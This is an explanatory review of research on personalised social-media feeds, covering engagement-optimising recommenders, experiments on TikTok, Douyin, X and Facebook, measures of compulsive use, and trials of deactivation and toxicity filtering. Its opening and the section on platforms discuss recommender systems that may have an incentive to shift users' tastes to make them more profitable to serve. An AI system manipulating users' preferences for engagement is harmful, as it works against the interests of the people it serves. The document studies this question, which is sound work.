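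Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes, and finds conditions under which recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. In a 2023 talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll treated it as an open question whether real systems act on the incentive to manipulate.

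### Which kind do platforms run?

Most published systems are hybrids. The weighted scores that X and Facebook use to rank posts are closer to the one-step recommender, but companies have been adding longer-term goals.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest optimises for long-term engagement. Pinterest's engineers considered return visits too rare and too delayed to train on directly, and full reinforcement learning hard to deploy because it needs huge amounts of data and must choose among an enormous number of items. They looked instead for behaviour within a session that predicts later use. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving items and exploring related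 ones in depth predicted this increase, while light browsing across many topics was associated with a lower chance of it once the engineers accounted for how much each person had seen.

Pinterest's ranking model now gives a recommendation credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit the later they occur. Pinterest uses this method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. Credit ends with the session, so training doesn't directly reward changing someone's tastes over several months. But long-run engagement still influences the system through the engineers' choices. They chose to reward these actions because they predict return visits, and they kept the method after live tests showed gains in retention.

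Another Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained the system that ranks related items to predict whether people would return to what they had saved. In a two-month test with around 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited items rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

Some services do use reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) compared it with a one-step policy in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, but this system also counted rewards only within a session. The Chinese video company Kuaishou tested a system that optimises for the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). On its short-video feed, average watch time rose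 by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

Some commercial systems therefore have the incentive that worries researchers, usually over a short horizon. None of these tests measured whether users' tastes changed, and better matching to existing tastes could explain all the gains.

### The bedtime reminders that kept people up

A feed can also change for weeks without any long-range planning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. The app has over 400 million daily users and ranks videos by a weighted score like X's. In 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for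 each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half from the boosted group. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign, overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

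Two checks support the result. People who never opened the app at night used it equally in both groups, and the campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking didn't control. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance. The main analysis overstates its precision because it treats each user's eight days as independent observations. But even if eight days gave no more information than one, the late-night effect would be over twelve standard errors from zero.

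The size of the effect is harder to believe. The campaign caused only about 16 in 100 users to see a reminder. If it worked solely through the reminders, those users' late-night use must have risen by about 93%, which is a lot for one short clip.

Luo and colleagues explain it as "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the software rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. The boost showed them such a video, they responded, and the software updated its estimate of their tastes. Their feeds then changed well beyond the reminders. In relative terms, the share of recommended videos about games rose 3.9% during the campaign week, the share about anime rose 2.2%, and the share about books fell 2.4%. These shifts largely persisted for eight more weeks. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment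 in people's feeds tended to gain the most.

However, the changes in the mix were small. Celebrity entertainment made up about 2% of recommendations, and its share rose by only 0.03 percentage points. The researchers therefore also credit better choices within each category, since people watched a larger fraction of what the app recommended in almost every category. Celebrity recommendations increased most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as the researchers' theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

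The increase in watching was spread across categories. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been mainly in celebrity videos and similar material. However, Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that people came to like the app more in general.

They prefer the explanation that the software detected tastes people already had, without changing them. But weeks of extra gaming videos could also have created some of that appetite, and viewing records alone aren't enough to separate the two effects. A better test would show both groups the same randomly chosen videos after the campaign. If the boosted group still watched more of the gaming videos, their tastes would probably have changed. If both groups behaved alike, the lasting difference would come from which videos the software selected for them.

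A recommender can harm users even when it only discovers a taste they already have. The wish for one more video at two in the morning may come from the impulsive self, and a system that learns to satisfy it can make it harder to sleep. In the experiment, a campaign intended to reduce late-night use increased it, but the experiment didn't measure sleep or regret, so we don't know whether these users were worse off.

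### Can users correct what the software has learned?

If part of the lasting change is in the software's estimate of a person, that person might try to correct the estimate. Kaplan and colleagues tested how well this works in their TikTok audit. After their automated accounts had searched for a topic and watched videos about it, the topic's share of the next 200 videos was 44.5% for cooking, 44.5% for sports betting and 38% for fitness. On accounts that had shown no interest in the topic, the shares were 8.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%.

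In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them reduced this to 16%, and pressing "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about the level of a feed with no history. The button worked even though the accounts had watched each cooking video before pressing it. In ten of the fifteen main runs, the button was more effective than skipping by a statistically significant margin.

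The researchers then had some accounts stop rejecting the topic and start watching it again, while matching accounts kept rejecting it. They counted a "relapse" when an account that had resumed watching received clearly more of the topic than its match.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
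| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Someone trying to stop watching betting videos may therefore find that the videos return after a few lapses, particularly if they had only been skipping them. But the audit doesn't establish that TikTok retains old interests. The researchers didn't compare the relapsing accounts, which had started watching the topic again, with new accounts watching it for the first time. TikTok might have responded just as quickly to the new accounts.

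The audit used automated accounts, which have no tastes to change, so it is evidence only about the feed. The accounts also never replaced the unwanted topic with another interest, as a real person probably would, and doing so might have pushed the topic out of the feed more effectively.

### What remains after the algorithm is off

On services where people follow accounts, a ranked feed can have an effect that lasts even after the user turns the ranking off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the summer of 2023, independently of the company. They randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters of the 4,965 who finished had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm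 on and turning it off.

Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Party loyalty, hostility between the parties and wellbeing didn't measurably change. Among people who started on the ranked feed, turning it off had no significant effect on political opinions.

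The accounts people followed may explain this. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the newest-first feed, so someone who turns the algorithm off still sees part of what it selected. In the newest-first feed participants would see after the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who hadn't. This lasting change in who people follow could also explain why an earlier study that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

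But no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off. The two results come from different people, who had chosen different feeds before the experiment began. Users of the newest-first feed were older and more often college-educated, for instance. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, though the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control people like to have over what they read. Participants were still on their assigned feeds when they took the final survey, so the experiment didn't measure how long the changes in opinion lasted.

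The preference shift in the simulations, which makes people more profitable to serve, also differs somewhat from a change in political opinion. Engagement and opinions changed together on X, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in opinion caused any of the extra engagement. Twitter's model in early 2023 predicted engagement with individual posts, so if X's ranking still worked that way in the summer, the shift in opinion may have been a side effect that its training never rewarded.

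## Do personalised feeds cause compulsive use?

Many people use social media more than they want to, and good experiments support this. Far fewer have symptoms that resemble a clinical addiction. It is much less certain that personalisation causes either problem, because few experiments have switched it off, and those were short and mostly small.

### How much use goes beyond what people planned?

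Allcott and colleagues measured overuse by giving people a way to limit their own use. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an Android app that recorded screen time. They tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the tracked apps.

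In one experiment, a randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override them. People who keep to their plans don't need limits, so any fall in use measures the gap between planned and actual use. Use fell by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature.

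To measure habit, the researchers randomly assigned some people a separate payment of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less apparently made people want them less later.

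To combine the two results, the researchers assumed that past use builds up a stock of habit, which changes every three weeks:

next habit stock = 0.30 × (current habit stock + current use)

They estimated that each unit of this stock adds 1.15 minutes to daily use. If temptation makes someone use the apps for one extra minute every day, the stock eventually settles 0.43 units higher, which adds another 0.49 minutes. Those minutes strengthen the habit, adding 0.24 minutes, then 0.12, and so on, so the original minute becomes about 1.96. The researchers treated the initial 24-minute gap as the direct effect of temptation. Multiplying that gap by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, or 31% of daily use.

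The experiment therefore measured only about half of the 31% directly, and one of its results conflicts with the model used to estimate the rest. Under that model, limits should work better as old habits fade, so the reduction should have grown from 24 minutes to about 41 by the last three of the twelve weeks. Instead, it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to prices and to limits. A cautious reader could instead rely on the measured reduction, which was about 16% of use.

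Even the measured figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the researchers assumed that limits removed all temptation, and their alternative methods mostly gave larger estimates. On the other hand, their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they think simply offering the feature would have had less effect. People who volunteer for a study of phone use may also be unusually keen to cut down. Adjusting the sample to match national demographics raised the estimate, but it can't correct for that.

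Self-control problems also affect some people much more than others. In the model, they add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42% did not want to change it, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

A smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) had already found signs of significant self-control problems. In a June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues repeated the 31% estimate, which still rests on the 2020 data. They note that short videos have become far more popular since then, which could have changed the amount of unwanted use.

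None of this evidence isolates the effect of personalisation. A limit on Instagram blocks messages from friends as well as the ranked feed, and a web browser has no single feed. The 31% figure covers every reason people used these apps more than they had planned.

### Is it an addiction or a habit?

Allcott and colleagues define "digital addiction" as habit formation combined with self-control problems, but a clinical diagnosis requires more. The main American diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's manual recognises gaming disorder. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* reports that neither manual lists social media addiction, and that researchers disagree about whether to call it excessive, pathological or problematic use.

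Researchers usually measure compulsive use with questionnaires. The Bergen scale asks about six symptoms: preoccupation with the service, needing more of it, using it to change one's mood, feeling bad without it, failing to cut down, and conflict with the rest of life. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an Instagram version in which people rate each symptom from 1 to 5 for the previous year. A total of at least 24 out of 30, or an average of 4 per symptom, counts as addictive use.

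The estimated rate depends heavily on the threshold. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one symptom that Allcott and colleagues classed as severe, and 84% had at least one they classed as moderate. Under a rule like this, one answer of 4 is enough to be counted, whereas someone who gave one 4 and five 1s on the Bergen scale would score only 9.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most people who think they are addicted to Instagram have a habit instead. They studied 1,204 American adults in two samples, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Psychology* (2025). The first sample, of 380 people, was roughly representative of American Instagram users. Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* reports that participants answered questions about symptoms such as withdrawal and about how mindlessly they used Instagram. About 18% at least partly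 agreed that they were addicted, and 5% strongly agreed, but only about 2% had symptoms consistent with a possible addiction, according to Particle.news' *USC Study Finds Many Adults Overstate Instagram Addiction*. So at most one in nine of those who felt addicted had such symptoms. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true number is probably smaller still, because a professional wouldn't diagnose everyone the scale identifies as at risk.

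Anderson and Wood also think the word "addiction" is harmful. They counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". Their research suggests that people who overestimate their addiction find self-control harder and feel guiltier, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025).

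This is a good argument against reading the 31% figure as a rate of illness, but a weaker one against concern about overuse. Someone who opens Instagram thirty times a day without thinking, and wishes they didn't, may have no cravings or withdrawal symptoms, but their use is compulsive in the sense that matters here. People who say in a survey that they are addicted may mean only that they use the app more than they want to, and many of them could be right about that.

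A low rate can still mean many people. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of 254 million American social media users, and 2% of that would be about five million. But Anderson and Wood studied adults on one service, so the rate may not apply to other services or to teenagers.

### What happens when people switch personalisation off?

Experiments can test for a causal effect by giving people a less personalised feed. *For you vs. for everyone* (Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, 2025) followed 88 TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalised feed. Usage figures came from screenshots, and participants completed a survey every day. In the second week, they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They felt more in control but enjoyed it less.

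The study had no control group, so something else that changed between the two weeks could explain part of the result. Participants also knew that their feed had changed and could probably guess what the researchers expected. Over a period longer than a week, people might have returned to their old level of use or moved to another app.

The loss of enjoyment makes the result harder to interpret, even if the new feed caused it, because a feed of dull videos is easy to put down. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, such a change could leave a person better or worse off. The table uses invented values and assumes that the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere. On the personalised feed, a wanted item is worth 2 and the considered self still wants another with probability 0.8. Without personalisation, these values fall to 1.6 and 0.75, and moreishness falls to 0.2.

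| Feed | Items watched | Unwanted items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, moreishness 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Personalised, moreishness 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Not personalised | 4.25 | 0.25 | 2.15 |

When personalisation is turned off, both users watch less, watch fewer items against their own wishes and get less from each item they want to watch. The first user's utility falls from 4 to 2.15, while the second's rises from 1 to 2.15. The findings of Dekker and colleagues fit either case.

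A larger experiment took place in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, studied 612 TikTok users over two weeks. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility towards political opponents.

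The researchers registered their plan in advance, and a control group went on using TikTok as normal, which makes the trial the best evidence so far that personalisation contributes to compulsive use. But a conference abstract that appears to describe the same trial, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mentions 700 participants. If so, about one in eight is missing from the results, which could bias them if the people who left were those who most disliked the new feed. The measure of problematic use also relies on participants' own reports, and they knew which feed they had.

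The failure to detect an effect on mental health is weak evidence that none exists. With about 300 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, but could easily miss one of 0.1. Accounting for participants' earlier answers would make smaller effects easier to detect, but probably not enough to rule them out.

Two trials on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, lasted longer. Gao (2022) registered the first in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*. It ran for four weeks with three groups of about 75 people. One group used Douyin normally, one logged out of their accounts and one stopped using the app. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports results from a four-week trial with the same three conditions. These results could come from the first trial or from the second, which was larger. After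 the four weeks, the people who had logged out used Douyin significantly less than those who had used it normally, reported working or studying more efficiently and had a lower opinion of the app. The people who had stopped completely showed no significant change in later use, and their mental health was worse.

These results would be important if they held up, because they suggest that a period with a plain feed weakens the habit more than a complete break does. Douyin may have given people a worse feed when they returned because it had gone four weeks without their data, but that doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the people who stopped using Douyin supplied no data either.

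Chance could explain it, though, especially if the results come from the smaller trial. With 75 people per group, a simple comparison would miss an effect smaller than about 0.32 standard deviations more than half the time. A significant result in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the two groups differ. Besides changing the ranking, logging out removes the user's followed accounts and conversations, and the app may still adjust to what a guest watches.

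The second trial, described in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* by Gao, Gao and colleagues, should be more precise than the first. The plan was to recruit 250 people for each group, with four weeks of treatment and four more of follow-up. The researchers pay participants 10 yuan for each week they comply, check automatically whether they have logged in, and collect screenshots of their time on other apps. The screenshots matter because someone who leaves Douyin may still watch personalised video on a rival app. The researchers also plan to ask whether Douyin's recommendations got worse. The trial was still running when Gao last updated its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (2025), in January 2025.

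Personalised feeds might also affect self-control more generally. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, report that turning off recommendations on short-video apps made young adults more patient. The effect appeared in men but not in women, which the researchers attribute to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. Subgroup differences often fail to replicate, so this explanation needs a separate test.

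### What can viewing records show?

Records from real accounts cover longer periods than these experiments, but they don't show what people would have done with a different feed. In 2025, the Washington Post analysed six months of data from more than 1,100 TikTok users. The For You feed supplied about 90% of the videos they watched, according to Particle.news' *Washington Post Study*, and many participants roughly doubled their daily viewing time.

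The increase was concentrated among people who started with little use. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that, in a part of the analysis covering 800 Americans, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours. *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) describes the same pattern.

Some of the rise among light users is probably regression to the mean. If the Post sorted people by their use at the start, the light group would include some who were having a quiet week and whose use would have risen afterwards on any app. The same effect should have lowered use among heavy users, so their steady four hours may hide a small rise. People who had given up TikTok were also less likely to be in the sample, which would make growth look more typical than it is.

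The Post also found more sessions per day and faster swiping, which resemble compulsive use. But people who enjoy the app more would also open it more often. TikTok's data archive doesn't include how long someone watched each video, so the Post combined users' records with details it collected on 14.8 million videos.

In an earlier study, researchers at the University of Washington (2024) analysed 9.2 million recommendations from 347 TikTok users. They attributed between a third and half of the first 1,000 videos each person saw to TikTok's predictions of what that person liked. Turning personalisation off may therefore replace only part of a new user's feed.

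Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to detect addiction directly in such records. They adapted the idea of a consumption stock from rational addiction theory and fitted this equation to individual viewing sessions:

preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT + error

Here C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, and T is a discounted total for earlier videos in the session. The researchers estimated preference by adding the predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched. They call it addiction when w is positive, meaning that earlier viewing goes with a stronger preference for the current video. They found a positive w in both of their short-video data sets, one of which covered 10,000 volunteers. In that data set, the estimated benefit from watching peaked after 6.7 minutes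 and then declined as people tired. Data from a shopping site showed almost no such pattern.

The equation has no term for a wish to stop. A positive w could mean that people are addicted, but it could also mean they watch more when they are in the mood, or that the app learns during a session what they would like to see. In the theory that Xu and colleagues borrowed, even a true addiction can be a rational choice.

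Each step through the session also cuts a video's weight in the stock by 90%, so if the videos are of similar length, about nine tenths of T comes from one video. This makes T a poor measure of a habit that builds up over several minutes. Xu and colleagues also conclude that young people are more prone to addiction. They base this on figures of 35.9% for young users, 34.1% for the middle-aged and 30.0% for older users. These add up to 100%, so they seem to give each age group's share of the people classed as addicted, not the rate of addiction within each group.

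The researchers then trained a language model, AddictSim, to imitate viewers, and used it to test feeds with more varied videos. In the simulation, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. But they used their own addiction equation both to reward the simulator during training and to judge the new feeds. Real viewers might respond differently, so the result is a reason to test varied feeds in an experiment but isn't evidence that they work.

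### Is it the ranking or the endless scroll?

None of the TikTok and Douyin trials was designed to remove autoplay or endless scrolling. They therefore estimate what personalisation adds to an app that already has these features, and can't show how much either feature matters.

Ranking alone can change how much people use an app, as it did in the Chinese sleep-reminder experiment. But even at the top of the typical range in Cunningham's survey, ranking makes people only 9% more active. Removing it would therefore reduce activity by about 8%, much less than 31%.

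That comparison is rough, because being active isn't the same as spending time, and ranking might replace wanted use with unwanted use without changing total use. The effect may also be larger on TikTok, where little of what people watch comes from accounts they follow. Still, the comparison suggests that ranking is only one of several causes of overuse on the older social networks.

These causes are hard to separate with surveys. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) reports that James Roberts and Meredith David compared TikTok with Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, and that they attribute TikTok's hold on people to its ease of use, accurate recommendations and element of surprise. But all three services combine personalised ranking with an endless feed, and people who already feel hooked on an app may rate its recommendations more highly.

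The effect of each feature could also depend on the other. Autoplay may have little effect when the next video is dull, and good recommendations may be easy to resist when the app pauses after each video. An experiment could test this by randomly giving people one of four versions of an app, with personalisation on or off and with or without a pause between videos. If the personalised feed with no pauses produced far more unwanted use than the other three, the combination would be the main problem, and either turning off personalisation or adding pauses would remove most of the harm.

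## Are people better off when they use these platforms less?

Adults who leave Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks feel slightly better on average. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far the finding applies to teenagers or predicts what would happen if everybody left at once.

### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest trial. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

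The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election, and offered everyone else $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Both groups knew they were in a deactivation study, so they had similar reasons to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

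After the election, participants said how often in the previous four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.09, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain because it is statistically significant on its own, but not after an adjustment for the 61 outcomes that the wider project examined.

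These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

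Seven earlier trials found an average improvement of 0.11, with estimates ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. The lowest and highest estimates both came from studies of about 150 people. Small studies often exaggerate effects, partly because striking results are easier to publish, so the newer, lower figures deserve more weight.

Some people gained more than others. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large, and the true effects could easily be zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger adults. These differences need confirmation because the researchers hadn't planned the comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups fell just short of statistical significance.

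People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among the quarter or so of participants who supplied usable records of their phone use, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and replaced essentially all of that time with other apps. The trial therefore mostly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, and provides little evidence about the benefits of using a phone less.

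The trial's participants and timing could make its results unrepresentative. Less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it, and all of them were willing to give up their account for $25 a week, which someone who depends on Facebook for company might well refuse. The control group's mood dipped by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, and deactivation removed more than half of that dip. However, people who were more involved in politics didn't gain significantly more from deactivation, though they probably would have if political stress were the main cause.

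Researchers have begun to use the same method on AI tools. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people and paid one group $80, or $40 a week, to stop using AI. The control group received about one day's pay at that rate. The paper reports that the people who stopped became less lonely and spent more time with others. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, five times the Facebook effect. If the true benefit is much smaller, a trial of this size will tend to overstate any benefit it detects.

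### Hiding the toxic posts

Removing insults from the feed, which someone might try instead of leaving a platform, seems to have made people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this with American desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*.

Participants installed a browser extension. For a random 60% of them, it hid every post and comment that a Google model predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This cut toxic material from 7.75% of what they saw to almost nothing. Half of the control group saw their normal feeds, and the other half had a similar share of content hidden at random.

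After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with filtered feeds. About 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms at the start, and filtering raised that share by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect, so gaps in the feed were probably not the cause. People with filtered feeds also didn't report noticing more of a change than the control group.

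The researchers attribute this result to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn what their friends are arguing about even from a rude post. The filter did more harm to people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. It had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic and users have weaker ties. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear allegiance came from the user's own side, so the filter often hid posts from political allies. But the loneliness figure comes from only about 171 people, and it falls to 0.21 when data from participants who answered those questions later are added.

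The main result also needs replicating before anyone relies on it. If it is right, removing about one item in thirteen, on desktop computers only, hurt people more than twice as much as leaving Facebook altogether helped them. The analysis covers the 664 of 1,394 enrolled people who used the extension and answered the six-week survey. People dropped out at similar rates in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

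Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer trial on the same three platforms, and three of the toxicity researchers also worked on it. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to a control group, which kept the platforms' own rankings, or to one of five new rankings, which a browser extension applied to their feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, either with ones likely to interest both parties or with ones that contradicted party stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

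Taken together, the new rankings changed wellbeing by −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019, so an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. People's reports of their experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, worsened slightly, by 0.038. Most of that decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties, so they were strong enough to have some effect.

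Ranking toxic posts lower had an effect of 0.003 on wellbeing, with a standard error of 0.027. This is hard to reconcile with a harm of 0.15 from hiding such posts. The results may differ partly because moving a post down the page is a milder change than removing it, and partly because one survey measured cheerfulness and energy while the other measured clinical symptoms.

Low exposure may explain the lack of an effect. The extension didn't work on phones, and it recorded only about 8.5 minutes a day of active use across the three sites. Eight minutes a day on a better feed might do little for someone who also spends an hour on the old one. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though many others had answered one before the election.

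### Time, content or comparison?

Total screen time is a poor explanation for the harm. People who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before, yet their mood seems to have improved a little. If minutes were what mattered, heavy users should also have gained more from leaving than light users, but the difference wasn't significant for either app. Time could still matter by displacing other things, such as sleep, which neither deactivation trial measured.

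Unpleasant content isn't a convincing explanation either, at least for the person reading it. Filtering it out appeared to hurt readers, and ranking it lower made no measurable difference. Switching between X's two feeds and turning off personalisation on TikTok also had no measurable effect on wellbeing or mental health. Toxic posts may still harm people who never see them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline.

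Unfavourable comparison with other people fits the evidence better. Young women seem to have gained most from leaving Instagram, which is full of carefully chosen pictures of other people's bodies and holidays. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin also proposed comparison as the explanation for their finding that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then, so at least some of the harm from social media doesn't require a ranking algorithm. An algorithm could still add to this harm by choosing the most enviable photographs.

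Comparison might even explain part of the toxicity result, because people may judge themselves more favourably when they see others being rude. People with filtered feeds rated their own qualities slightly lower relative to other people's, though this finding wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. None of these trials tested the effect of comparison directly by hiding only the posts that provoke envy.

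### The dispute over teenagers

The Facebook and Instagram trial included only adults, but the most heated debate is about teenagers. Since about 2012, American teenagers have reported more depression and distress, and their rates of self-harm and suicide have risen. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause. Haidt also blames overprotective parenting and a lack of free play. Researchers including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence for large harm is weak.

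The case that social media does large harm starts with timing, since teenagers' mental health declined as social media became nearly universal among them. But other things changed in the same years, and economic conditions plausibly hurt teenagers too. Suicides also began rising around 2008, before the other trends began. Part of the increase in hospital visits for self-harm reflects changes in how hospitals record them, but a substantial rise remains after adjusting for this.

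Sceptics point out that heavy users report only slightly worse mental health than light users, and that people who quit in trials improve only slightly. They argue that both effects should be much larger if social media were the main cause of such a steep decline. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) lists recent sceptical work by Currie (2025), Lemahieu and colleagues (2025), and Cheng and colleagues (2026).

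Haidt and Zach Rausch replied in 2026 that some of the effects in trials aren't really small, and that averages hide greater harm to girls. The Instagram trial gives them some support. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations from 2008 to 2022, and five extra weeks without Instagram improved the mood of people that age by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn against treating the 17% as Instagram's share of the rise in distress, because a whole country adopting the app over fifteen years could have a very different effect from one person leaving it for five weeks.

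Felton's argument rests on the difference between what trials measure and what Haidt and Twenge claim. Trials measure what happens when people, usually adults, quit, usually for a few weeks, while Haidt and Twenge's claim is about what happens when children join and stay for years, along with all their friends. Someone who learned at thirteen to compare herself constantly with others may not lose the habit in three weeks, and a teenager who quits alone still goes to school with classmates who haven't quit.

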